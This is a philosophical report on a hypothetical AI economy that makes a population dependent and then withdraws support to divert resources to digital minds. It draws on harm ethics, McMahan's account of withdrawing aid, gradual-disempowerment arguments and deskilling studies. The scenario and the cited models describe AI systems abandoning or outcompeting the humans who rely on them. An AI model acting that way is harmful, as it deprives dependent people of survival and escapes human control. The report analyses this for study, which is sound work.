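# Induced dependence and the wrong of withdrawing support from people who have given up self-sufficiency

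## The case in question and the ideas needed to judge it

People have an induced dependence on a supporter when they need its support because its conduct led them to give up their alternatives. A charity that hands out free grain until the local farmers have sold their ploughs has induced dependence, even if it did not intend to. Moral philosophers approach the subject through the ethics of harm, aid and promising, and lawyers through cases in which one person relied on another's word or conduct and suffered a loss as a result. Both ask what the supporter owes when it wants to stop giving support.

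In the hypothetical case at issue, an economy run by AI systems supplies a whole population so well that people abandon their own production, skills and infrastructure. The economy later stops supplying them so that its resources can go to digital minds, which are computer systems capable of subjective experience. Stopping might harm those people, or it might only end a benefit they had no claim to keep. If stopping is wrong, it is far from obvious why.

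### The three stages

At the start, the people are self-sufficient, meaning that as a group they meet their basic needs with production, skills and infrastructure they control. They may trade among themselves, so a baker need not grow wheat.

Then an AI economy, the provider, begins to supply food, medicine, energy and other necessities better and more cheaply than people can. Nobody is forced to accept them. Farms close because no one needs their crops, young people do not learn the old trades, and the workshops and power lines that people used to maintain fall into disrepair.

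In the last stage, withdrawal, the provider ends its support while people still depend on it. This does not return them to where they began, because the farms and the farmers are gone.

This report uses a running example with fictitious figures to keep the stages apart. In it, a person lives for 60 years. A year of self-sufficiency is worth 40 units of welfare, a year of support is worth 100, and a year after abrupt withdrawal is worth 5. Whether the good years make up for the bad ones depends on how many there are of each and what we compare the whole life with.

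If people dropped from 100 back to 40, they would lose little more than a windfall. The problem is that they drop below 40. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, builds a bargaining model with the same structure. If cooperation with AI breaks down, humans get (1 − δ) times what they had before AI, where δ is the fraction they lose. In Mohseni's model they lose it by fighting, or because the AI competes with them for land, energy and materials and takes these. In the present case they lose it because they have given up their own means of support. In both cases, people can be worse off after an arrangement ends than if it had never begun.

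People may find it hard to go back to farming. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) gives a reason to think so, using a mathematical model of people who delegate tasks to AI. The model assumes that disuse causes forgetting, and that learning takes both practice and some existing ability. Under these assumptions, recovery becomes prohibitively slow once human capability is close to zero. This is a result about a model and not evidence that people are in fact losing their skills.

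### Why a provider might stop

The motive in Mohseni's model is selfish. If an AI needs nothing from humans, has nothing to fear from them and does not care about them, every unit of resources it leaves them makes it less able to achieve its own goal. The present case is harder to judge because the provider stops its support in order to help someone else.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) introduces the idea of a super-beneficiary, a being that gains far more well-being from a given resource than a human does. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that a theory which only adds up welfare would sacrifice everyone to it. The paper lists nine ways digital minds might become something like super-beneficiaries. Some are mundane. A digital mind needs no housing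 and catches no diseases, so it may need few resources. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, scarcity would be a strong reason to favor the ten. Fast hardware might also let a digital mind live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Other ways are more speculative, such as pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce.

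Suppose such beings already exist. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a simple utilitarian, who holds that one ought always to produce the greatest total welfare, must then conclude that all resources should go to them, even if humanity perishes. Many other moral theories reject that conclusion, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that the problem remains even if we reject utilitarianism. In their example, digital minds multiply quickly and have as good a claim to a universal basic income as humans do, so an equal payment to everyone soon falls below what a human needs to survive.

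It also matters whether the digital minds already exist. If they do, the provider is choosing between two groups with needs. If it would have to create them, then on some views of population ethics it has no moral reason to do so, because those views hold that we have moral reason to make people happy but not to create new people who would be happy.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate properties of individuals with properties of populations. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual that is unusually good at turning resources into its own well-being, yet the first route they list is that digital minds could become very numerous. The objection is fair. The provider would still have a motive, since many ordinary digital minds could also yield more welfare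 per unit of energy than humans do. But someone who refuses to add up small claims from many individuals could more easily resist the claims of many ordinary minds than the claim of one super-beneficiary.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 researchers and forecasters from early 2025. Their answers suggest that digital welfare will come mainly from large numbers of minds rather than from a few with vastly more welfare capacity than a human. The median respondent put the probability that digital minds are possible in principle at 90%, and the probability that someone will have created one by 2050 at 50%. Assuming that the first is a machine-learning system built by 2040, the median estimate was that digital minds would collectively match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of its creation. Ten years after the first digital mind,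 respondents expected beings with more than 1,000 times human welfare capacity to account for a median of 7.5% of all digital-mind welfare, and the most common answer was zero. Some doubted that "1,000 times" means anything here. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably leans towards people who already take digital minds seriously.

### Doing harm and allowing harm

Someone who holds a swimmer's head under water does harm, while someone who watches a swimmer drown instead of throwing a nearby life preserver allows harm. In both cases the agent could have prevented the death. Consequentialists judge acts by their results alone, but most other people think it takes much more to justify doing harm than allowing it.

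The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* surveys the debate over whether doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. The best-known challenge to this view comes from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in meaning to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith, and Rachels concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Warren Quinn replies that the distinction between doing and allowing concerns what it takes to justify an act, and that two unjustified acts can be equally bad even if one would have been much easier to justify. The police need less reason to enter a house than a neighbour does, yet a police break-in without any good reason is at least as bad as a neighbour's.

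Quinn and Philippa Foot both appeal to rights to explain why doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. On their view, doing harm violates a right against interference, while allowing harm violates, at most, a right to aid, which is weaker. Quinn adds that if others could injure a person whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose, he would have no real say over his body, which would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder replies that this does not pick out anything special about rights against interference, because one could divide rights arbitrarily, give one set priority, and defend the division with a rationale no worse than Quinn's.

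Whether withdrawing support does harm or merely allows it affects whether a provider may withdraw in order to help the digital minds that are waiting. A rescuer who can reach either one drowning person or five should normally go to the five. A driver taking five people to hospital for an urgent antidote may not run over one person who is blocking the road, even if the five will otherwise die. The digital minds correspond to the five in these cases. If withdrawal merely allows people to fall to 5, the provider is like the rescuer, and the greater gain to the digital minds is a good reason to withdraw. If withdrawal does harm, the provider is like the driver, and the greater gain is not enough by itself to justify withdrawal.

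We cannot tell whether withdrawing support does harm or merely allows it just by asking whether the provider acts. On Foot's view, an actor who fails to turn up spoils the play, and does not merely allow something else to spoil it. In an example of Jonathan Bennett's, a benefactor phones a lawyer to cancel a regular payment and a child starves, which looks like allowing harm even though the benefactor acted. Philosophers dispute both examples. Still, it would be odd if the answer depended on whether the provider throws a switch or fails to send the next shipment.

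It is also unclear whether past generosity relaxes the constraint. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, report an argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that doing good lacks the special moral significance of doing harm. If they are right, supplying 100 for decades would not obviously entitle the provider to do harm afterwards.

### Duties owed to someone

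If the provider acts wrongly, a separate question is whom it wrongs. A directed duty is owed to a particular person, who has a claim to its performance. Someone who breaks such a duty not only acts wrongly but also wrongs that person. Other duties are not owed to anyone in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) gives the example of a rich person's duty to give to charity. Giving nothing may be wrong, but no one recipient can complain of being cheated.

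The difference shows in what the person may do about it. Darwall (2013), in *Bipolar Obligation*, points out that only the person who received a promise has the standing to insist on performance, release the promiser, claim an apology after a breach, or forgive. *Directed Duties and Moral Repair* focuses on what happens after the wrong, and argues that without directed duties we would lose a form of recognition that comes as close as anything can to repairing it.

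If the provider's only duty is to produce as much welfare as it can, it fulfils that duty by moving the energy to beings that make better use of it, and the people left at 5 have no special complaint. If the provider instead owes those people continued support, making digital minds happy does not fulfil the duty, and only the people themselves can waive it. Such a duty could still give way to something weightier, and Darwall accepts that an agent must finally ask what it ought to do all things considered. But a provider that justifiably broke a directed duty might still owe the people it let down an explanation or compensation, which it would not owe if it had never had the duty.

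A duty not to allow harm can be directed, meaning owed to a particular person, so the distinction between directed and undirected duties does not match the one between doing and allowing harm. In de Kenessey's (2019) example, a bystander with a life preserver owes it to a drowning person to throw it. So even if withdrawing support only allows harm, it may wrong someone.

A well-known difficulty with rights to aid, pressed by the philosopher Onora O'Neill, is that without institutions it is unclear who has to provide the aid. In a case of induced dependence, the answer may be the party that led these people to give up their farms and has been feeding them ever since.

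### Three possible wrongs

Complaints about the provider tend to run together three charges that need different arguments.

One charge is that it was wrong to make people dependent. If so, the provider did wrong while everyone was living at 100, and would have done wrong even if the supply had never failed, because people had lost the ability to look after themselves and lived at someone else's discretion. Anyone who makes this charge has to explain what was wrong with offering good things to adults who were free to refuse them.

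Another charge is that withdrawing the support is wrong. Taken by itself, this charge does not depend on how the need arose. It would apply equally if drought had ruined the farms and the provider had merely stepped in. The argument for it has to rest on the people's present need or on the act of cutting them off.

The remaining charge concerns the provider's conduct as a whole. Perhaps the provider was free to offer support, and would have been free to refuse it to strangers, but was not free to lead people into giving up their own means and then refuse them. On this view, neither step need be wrong by itself, and the provider can avoid the wrong either by continuing its support or by restoring people's ability to provide for themselves.

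In the literature on harm, the cases closest to this last charge are about letting oneself do harm. In one, an agent poisons a teapot in the morning, and the victim will drink from it in the afternoon unless the agent warns them. Nathan Hanna argues that failing to warn is neither simply killing nor simply letting die. The agent must warn this one victim even if that means leaving five strangers to drown, which is more than we ask of an ordinary rescuer. Yet the agent may not run over an innocent person to give the warning in time, even if five people are about to drink the tea, which suggests that staying silent would not be quite as grave as a new killing. Charlotte Unruh treats such cases as part of a wider class in which an agent contributes to a harm in more than one way, and gives past carbon emissions as an example.

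If Hanna is right, an agent's earlier conduct can make it morally worse for them to stand by later. The parallel with the provider is imperfect, though, because poison in a teapot is a threat as soon as it is added, while free food threatens no one until the supply stops, which happens only if the provider decides to stop it.

### What the case takes for granted

The case treats the provider as one agent with one history and one decision to make. Mohseni does the same for most of the bargaining model, then examines what changes when the AI side consists of competing variants. A real AI economy would probably have many parts, and the part that ended the supply might not be the part that closed the farms. It would then be much harder to bring a charge about a course of conduct.

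The provider must also be able to owe duties. Frances Kamm argues that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a human can, so reasons against harming that rest on the victim's status apply to both. Reasons that rest on the agent's own point of view may not apply to a machine without experiences, and this could count against the provider. Fiona Woollard defends the permission to allow harm partly on the ground that a person's body and belongings would not truly be their own if others could always claim them when in need, and it is doubtful that an AI economy has a comparable interest in being left alone. Readers who think that no machine can owe anything may substitute the people who control it for the provider.

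Finally, the case assumes that humans have no ownership claim that would settle the matter. If they owned the machines, or the land and energy the machines run on, diverting the output would look like taking their property, and nobody would need a theory of dependence to object. Shulman and Bostrom think preserving human property rights could be a defensible compromise in a world shared with digital minds. The absence of any such human claim is a large assumption, since an economy of this kind would presumably have started on human land with human capital.

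## How people lose the ability to provide for themselves

People can lose the ability to feed themselves without anyone seizing their farms. If a provider supplies bread for less than a farmer spends on seed and fuel, the farmer loses money on every crop and stops planting. At that point the change is easy to undo, because the tractor still runs and the farmer remembers when to sow.

People lose their skills next. Farmers who stop farming get out of practice, but the larger loss is that nobody trains to replace them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "anticipatory disinvestment" for what happens when people expect machines to take over a task and stop spending time and money on learning it, even before the machines can do it. Similarly, a 20-year-old who expects free food for life has little reason to spend years learning to grow it.

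When people stop farming, they gradually lose what they would need to start again. They sell their tractors for scrap, irrigation channels silt up, and stored seed gradually stops germinating unless someone grows a fresh crop from it. Farmers also rely on businesses that need many customers. A mill cannot cover its costs with grain from three farms, and a factory cannot stay open making parts for ten tractors. Once these businesses close, the remaining farmers cannot carry on even if they want to. Agricultural colleges also close and seed inspectors leave, and a good deal of knowledge that no single farmer ever had is lost.

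People lose bargaining power as they lose the ability to support themselves. In the running example, people who can still support themselves at 40 units of welfare a year can refuse any offer that would leave them with less. Once they would have only 5 units on their own, they are better off accepting an offer of 6. They cannot threaten to strike, because the provider does not need their work.

### Why sensible choices add up to dependence

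This example assumes for now that a person with 60 years to live could stay self-sufficient alone. Someone who keeps farming gets 40 units a year instead of 100 while support lasts, a loss of 60, and 40 instead of 5 after it is withdrawn, a gain of 35. Farming leaves the person better off overall only if support ends within about 22 years. Anyone who expects it to last longer does better to give up the farm.

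In reality the lone farmer does even worse, because the mill and the parts factory have closed. A shared reserve of working farms, seed and trained farmers would be a cheaper precaution. Suppose it costs each person 2 units a year while the support lasts, and keeps life after withdrawal at 40 instead of 5. Suppose also that the support lasts 50 years, that everyone then has ten years left to live, and that one person's payment makes no noticeable difference to the reserve. Each person's lifetime welfare is then:

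| | Everyone else pays | Nobody else pays |
|---|---|---|
| This person pays | 5,300 | 4,950 |
| This person does not pay | 5,400 | 5,050 |

Whatever the others do, each person gains 100 by not paying. If nobody pays, everyone ends up with 5,050 instead of the 5,300 they could have had. This can happen even if nobody is foolish or short-sighted. It is even harder to avoid if the support lasts for generations, because the people who close the farms will die before the support ends.

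*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) similarly argues that as AI gets better at making decisions, those who insist on deciding for themselves get worse results, so people hand over more decisions and humanity gradually loses skills such as critical thinking.

A government could solve the problem in the table by taxing everyone 2 units and running the reserve itself, much as governments pay for flood defences. Citizens can therefore avoid dependence, but they may need a government that still acts for them when it no longer needs their work.

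### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep supporting people who can no longer provide for themselves. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems have also always depended on people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which has limited how badly the systems could treat people. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been present.

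AI could remove firms' and governments' need for people, and with it a reason to serve them. As firms replace workers with AI, people have less to spend, and the economy produces less of what they want. A government that lives off taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to those of oil states, which depend less on their citizens because they do not need to tax them. A government that also automates its police and army no longer has to worry that soldiers will refuse an order. Ruinous ideas have tended to disappear because the communities that adopted them failed, but AI systems could keep producing such ideas and passing them on to one another after those communities are gone.

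Even a healthy government may fail to correct a failing economy, because AI companies can spend their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion to win rules that bring them still larger profits. Remedies can also backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens who used to fund the government now live on its payments, which gives it leverage over them.

In the most extreme version of the scenario, people cannot afford necessities even though the economy is very rich overall. AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and businesses stop maintaining the supply chains that keep humans alive because human customers have so little money. This could happen without anyone deciding to abandon them. The hypothetical provider does decide to abandon people, so it is clear whose conduct to judge in that case.

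*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay by Tom Davidson, objects that people would still own capital after wages disappeared. They would receive the income from it and could have AI invest for them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to humans. Davidson also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could all lose power when truthful AI advisers would warn them. He finds the argument convincing only when it involves misaligned AI, which does not pursue what people want, or a few humans gaining power over everyone else.

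This is a good reason to doubt that all humans would lose power, but a weaker reason to think they would stay self-sufficient. Someone who lives on dividends from an AI company has a legal claim to food but cannot grow it, and the claim is worth little if the state stops enforcing it. Unlike a worker who loses their savings, a shareholder whose labour nobody wants cannot earn back what they lose. Davidson also expects economic power to become concentrated, in which case most people might depend on a small group of owners.

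Davidson also argues that people can respond to a gradual problem as it emerges. This assumes they notice it in time. People living at 100 may see nothing wrong until the supplies stop, although truthful AI advisers might also help them notice the problem earlier.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including only the feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out organised resistance and social conflict, which often changed the course of earlier technologies. The table above also leaves them out, because it treats people as unable to organise. If Jedlička is right, the slide into dependence could stop or reverse at many points. I expect resistance to work best early, while people still have labour to withhold.

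### Measured losses of skill

Researchers have begun to measure one part of this process, the loss of skill among people who work with AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who were looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still performed some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations, down from 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced. The doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, so the drop was not due to beginners failing to learn.

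The comparison was not randomised, and the two groups of patients differed, with more men in the later group, for instance. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but other differences may remain. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which could greatly affect how many growths they found. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skills in this way.

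A newer study, however, found no significant loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, this was 28.3% before using AI and 27.2% after giving it up, a difference that could be due to chance. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, not significantly different from where they began.

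Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when their unaided performance fell, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may wear off. The Norwegian data make a large, lasting decline look unlikely. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the period of AI use were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate, 0.69, lies below that range, though the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

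People who have never had a skill may be more vulnerable than experts. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant, then tested them without it. According to an account published by the AI company Anthropic, the 52 mostly junior developers averaged 50% on the quiz if they had used AI and 67% if they had not. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but this could have been chance. Those who let the AI do the work averaged below 40%, while those who asked it to explain things averaged 65% or more. These subgroups were tiny, and the developers chose how to use the AI, so keener learners may have asked more questions.

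*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger randomised experiments with 1,222 participants in total. In one, people solved fraction problems, and some of them had an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The people who had used AI solved 71% of these, against 77% in the control group. The gap was much wider in an earlier version of the experiment, 57% against 74%, but the rules for excluding participants may have removed more weak performers from the control group. AI users also skipped more problems in the earlier version, but in the second the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

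These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short for anyone to lose a skill built up over years. It seems more likely that the control group benefited from practice that the AI users missed. Missing practice would still matter in a society that relies on AI for decades, because people who never practise don't become experts who could teach others.

Experiments have found both gains and losses in people's unaided performance after they use AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews the evidence and includes an experiment in which access to an AI assistant raised people's later unaided test scores. In another, with about a thousand high-school students, those who practised with an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse on an exam than students without AI, but those whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers showed no detectable loss. Fan concludes that no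 existing study supports a claim that AI helps or harms skills across whole populations. The experiments are small, and the large datasets on AI use do not record whether people can later work without it.

Even a study of a whole population would capture only part of the hypothetical case. The Polish doctors still had hospitals, instruments and colleagues, but people whose provider has left may lack seed, fuel and a working mill even if some of them are skilled farmers.

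### Trappers and the Hudson's Bay Company

Whole communities have sometimes come to rely on an outside supplier. From 1670 the Hudson's Bay Company, an English company, bought furs from Indigenous trappers in what is now Canada. In their economic history of the fur trade, Carlos and Lewis describe people in the trade's earliest days exchanging small animals' pelts for knives, other iron goods and textiles. OpenTextBC's *Commerce collusion and conflict in the 18th century* describes how a peace between the Cree and the Chipewyan in 1715 helped guns and iron goods spread north, and how the Chipewyan came to depend more on trade. The Cree, who had the best access to British guns, were expanding at their neighbours' expense. A community with armed, expanding neighbours could not easily give up guns, even if it had managed well without them before.

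The company had considerable bargaining power because, as eCampusOntario's *Economies prior to the late 20th Century* explains, it was both the only seller of trade goods and the only buyer of furs in the areas it controlled. It did not pay Indigenous people in cash until the late nineteenth century, when the railway was bringing rival traders closer. Until then, trappers had to sell their furs at the post where they wanted to buy goods.

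The company also gave relief when food ran short. Arthur J. Ray's essay in *The Subarctic Fur Trade* (1984) covers these shortages and the company's part in Native welfare from 1670 to 1930. Whatever its other motives, the company had a commercial reason to help, because it needed living trappers who knew where to find fur. The AI economy in the hypothetical case has no such reason to keep people alive.

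Historians disagree about how dependent Indigenous peoples became on the trading posts. Ruten (2017) writes in *Examining Patterns of Food Exchange and Dependency at Moose Fort, 1783-1785* that many have argued or assumed that they soon needed the posts to survive. Ruten tests this by looking at food exchanged between the company's men at Moose Fort and the Cree who lived nearby. Food is a good test because people need it to survive, whereas a family may prefer an iron kettle to a bark container without being in danger if the kettles stop coming.

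Company journals from Lake Nipigon for 1828 to 1838 suggest that dependence there was limited. The local Anishinabe wanted only a narrow range of goods. Many of them cut back sharply on trapping and spent more time getting their own food along the lakeshore.

Some of the disagreement may come from generalising across different places and periods. *The Indian and the Fur Trade*, a review of the literature, agrees with Daniel Francis and Toby Morantz that there were many fur trades rather than one. Coutts (2018), in *We See Hard Times Ahead of Us*, finds severe decline at York Factory, a post on Hudson Bay, but much later, between 1880 and 1925. The Cree and Metis there had been independent traders, hunters and wage labourers, but became a colonised people with fewer ways to make a living. Colonisation makes this a poor parallel for a population that gives up its farms only because free food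 is more convenient.

### What makes dependence reversible

Dependence need not be permanent. The people at Lake Nipigon could go back to feeding themselves because the lake still had fish and they still knew how to catch them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction about political power, counting people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it.

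A population that has lost its supplies has to rebuild before its stores run out. Six months of food lasts a year if people can still produce half of what they need, because they use up the store half as fast. A store of S months lasts S/(1 − q) months, where q is the fraction of their needs that people can still meet themselves. If rebuilding takes three years, a six-month store is enough only if they can still meet five-sixths of their needs. A few working farms therefore help little over a period this long unless people also have large stores.

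People who have given up farming could plausibly need three years to feed themselves again. Suppose each grain of wheat sown yields ten, and they have kept enough seed for 1% of the fields they need. The first harvest provides seed for 10% of the fields and the second for all of them, so only the third can feed everyone. Until then they must resow every grain, however hungry they are. Extra workers cannot speed this up, and a missing pump or fertiliser plant could delay it further.

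Rebuilding also takes longer if nobody alive has done the work before. The Norwegian doctors had learned their skill before they used AI, and they showed no clear loss of skill when they stopped using AI. A generation that never learned to farm would have to start from manuals, if it still had them. In the model in *The enrichment paradox*, recovery is slowest from such a low starting point. Fan points out that societies have adapted to new technology by educating the next generation, which works only if people can still learn the skills they need.

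Finally, people need somewhere to work. If data centres for digital minds now occupy the old farmland and use its irrigation water, even experienced farmers with good seed will have nowhere to plant.

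## Is ending support an act of harm or a refusal to go on helping?

When the provider stops, people who have no farms, seed or land begin to starve. It is hard to say whether the provider kills them or lets them die. It acts by sending its energy elsewhere, and they die as a result. But it takes away only its own help, and refusing to help someone is normally a clear case of allowing harm.

McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, tries to identify the criteria people use to judge whether someone who removes life-saving aid has killed or let die. On his account, this depends mainly on who was providing the aid.

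### Whose help is it?

Several of McMahan's cases build on an example from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. A woman wakes in hospital to find that someone has connected her to a violinist with failing kidneys, who will die without the use of hers. In McMahan's variation, the Enemy, she agrees to stay until the violinist can survive alone, but one night an enemy of his disconnects him, and he dies of his kidney disease. It seems absurd to say that the enemy merely allowed the death, although he only removed a protection. If the woman had disconnected herself, most people would say that she let the violinist die, even though she would have removed the same tubes and he would have died of the same disease.

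In the Aborted Rescue case, a swimmer is pulling a drowning man to shore when the man panics and starts to drag him under. The swimmer pushes him off and swims away, and the man drowns. If the swimmer had never gone to help, he would only have let the man die, and it would be strange if trying to save him first meant that the swimmer killed him.

McMahan concludes that people who withdraw their own aid stop saving the victim and so let the victim die. In his view, an outsider who removes someone else's aid usually kills, because the outsider intervenes against a person who would otherwise have lived.

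Withdrawing aid can be an act of harm even when the agent provided that aid. In the Pipe Sealer, an earthquake cracks a pipe at a factory, and a worker seals it before toxic chemicals reach the water supply. Years later he returns and removes the seal, and someone dies. The worker kills that person, because the seal had long been working without further effort from him. Similarly, a swimmer who brings a drowning man ashore and then carries him back out to sea does harm rather than merely ceasing to help.

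The aid must therefore still be in progress. On McMahan's view it can be, even when the provider has nothing left to do, as long as the person survives by using the provider's body, money, machines or other resources. Someone who has lent a dying man a life-support machine lets him die by ending the loan, whether by unplugging him or by not recharging the battery.

Daily food deliveries are clearly aid still in progress. If the provider dug wells that villagers have maintained ever since, and now returns to fill them in, it does what the worker did to the pipe. A power station that people run themselves, but with spare parts from the provider, falls somewhere in between.

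The Enemy may seem like a killing only because the enemy is malicious. Fiona Woollard tests this in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* with two cases in which the motive is the same. Someone jumps from a burning building towards a safety net, and a bystander moves the net to save his wife, who is trapped in another burning building. Woollard thinks that if the bystander owns the net, he merely allows the death and is permitted to move it, but if the person who jumped owns it, moving it does harm and is impermissible. Like the bystander, the provider acts without malice, since it wants its energy for digital minds.

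So far McMahan's account favours the provider, assuming that the provider owns the energy and factories, the deliveries are still in progress, and no outsider has cut them off.

### Hunger or the loss of the farms

The verdict is less favourable if the provider created the danger it has been holding off. Suppose a man infects someone with a fatal disease, keeps the victim alive by connecting their bodies, and later disconnects himself. McMahan would still say that by disconnecting, the man lets the victim die. But the disease then kills the victim, so the man has killed him by infecting him.

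In McMahan's fuller definition, an agent lets a victim die, and does not kill, if four things are true:

1. The victim was already at some risk of dying within a certain period, independently of anything the agent might do.
2. The agent is not responsible for the victim's being at that risk.
3. The victim dies.
4. The victim could have survived if the agent had provided help or had continued to provide it.

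The open questions are what put the people at risk and whether the provider is responsible for it. Nobody disputes that they die or that more food would have saved them.

Perhaps the threat is simply the human need for food, which the provider did not create. Farms used to meet that need, then the deliveries did, and now the provider has stopped them. McMahan accepts that an inborn need of this kind can count as a threat. On his view, parents who go on holiday and leave a healthy baby unfed let it die, even though no accident or disease endangers it. People without farms are now just as helpless. They also closed the farms themselves, for sensible reasons, and the provider only offered them cheap bread.

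Alternatively, the threat is the loss of the farms. Hunger was little danger to the farmers while their barns were full, just as gravity is little danger to someone standing on a sound floor. McMahan says people are under threat in the usual sense when an abnormal chain of events has damaged their earlier ability to keep themselves safe. The farmers once had that ability, unlike a baby.

Two of McMahan's remarks support this second reading. He says that someone who takes back a life-support machine merely lets the patient die, other things being equal, but that things are not equal if, for example, the loan caused the patient to lose access to other support. He also says that someone does more than merely allow a fish to die if they take it from a place where it could survive unaided, make it dependent on a tank, and then stop providing what it needs.

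Both remarks nearly describe induced dependence. They leave little doubt about how McMahan would judge a provider that had caused people to lose their farms, but it is less clear that this provider did. Unlike the fish, which did not choose the tank, the farmers sold their own tractors. If they understood the risk and could easily have kept their farms, they bear much of the responsibility for their position.

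But they may have had less choice than this suggests, since no farmer alone could keep the mill open or maintain a shared reserve. A provider that bought up the farmland for data centres, or urged people to scrap their tractors, did far more to create the danger than one that only offered bread. I think even a provider that only offered bread bears some responsibility if it could see the farms closing and knew it might one day leave.

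McMahan also imagines a fish hatched in its owner's aquarium, in water the owner has always supplied. He concludes that removing this fish from the water lets it die, though he admits the case is murky. People born after the farms closed seem to be in the same position, as they have never been able to feed themselves. If so, the provider would do more than let an old farmer die by cutting him off, but would merely let his granddaughter die by cutting her off, which is hard to believe. The comparison probably fails, because the fish never had a sea to lose, whereas the granddaughter was born into a community that would otherwise still have had farms.

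If the provider did create the danger, McMahan's account implies that withdrawing support is still letting people die, and that the provider killed them by what it did decades earlier, when it was handing out bread. This is a strange result, but a simpler case makes it easier to accept. A man digs a pit across a footpath and stands beside it to warn walkers. The pit hurts nobody while he is there, but if he goes home and someone falls in, he cannot defend himself by saying that he only stopped giving warnings.

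It is unclear how much this should count against the provider now. Nathan Hanna's judgements about the poisoned teapot suggest that failing to stop one's own earlier act from killing someone is worse than letting a stranger die, but not as bad as killing. In *Letting Climate Change*, Charlotte Unruh attributes the first difference to the intuition that it matters who created the threat. Ingmar Persson, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, finds both differences hard to justify. He sees no reason why what an agent is doing now should matter more than what they did earlier, and he thinks it self-indulgent for agents to care more about their own violations of rights than about everyone else's. If Hanna is right, the provider needs a stronger reason to stop than a rescuer needs to leave one person and save five, but a weaker reason than would justify running someone over.

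Even if hunger was the only threat all along, the provider may still do something very wrong by ending support. McMahan thinks that parents who starve their baby let it die, and that this is at least as bad as a typical wrongful killing because of their relationship to the child. He also doubts how much the distinction between killing and letting die can matter. On the last page of the 1993 article, he considers a choice between killing one person to save two and letting the two die. He finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than all the good in a whole human life.

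### Does ownership belong in the test?

In *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, Persson and Savulescu (2005) object to the version of this account in McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing*. They think that removing life-sustaining aid always causes the recipient's death, whoever provided the aid. On their definition, people let something happen only if it would also have happened had they made no decision at all, for instance because they were unconscious. A mother who does not feed her baby lets it die, because the baby would also have died if she had been unconscious. But someone who disconnects himself from a patient causes the patient's death, because the tubes would have stayed in if he had fainted.

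Tony Bland was an English patient in a persistent vegetative state. In 1993 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, authorised removing his feeding tube and treated this as letting him die. Persson and Savulescu argue instead that removing the tube caused his death, whereas not replacing the food bag when it ran out would have let him die.

On this definition, whether the provider causes deaths or lets people die depends on how it makes deliveries. It causes deaths if it cancels deliveries that would otherwise continue automatically, but lets people die if each shipment needs a new decision and it doesn't send the next one. Persson and Savulescu do not think this affects what the provider may do, because they deny that the distinction between killing and letting die matters morally.

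They also say it would be absurd if people could not withdraw aid they were free never to give. This is convincing for the violinist, who would have died if the aid had never begun, but much less so for induced dependence. In the running example, people have 40 units of welfare a year if a provider never starts helping, but only 5 if it starts and then stops. A provider could therefore be free not to start helping without being free to stop once it has.

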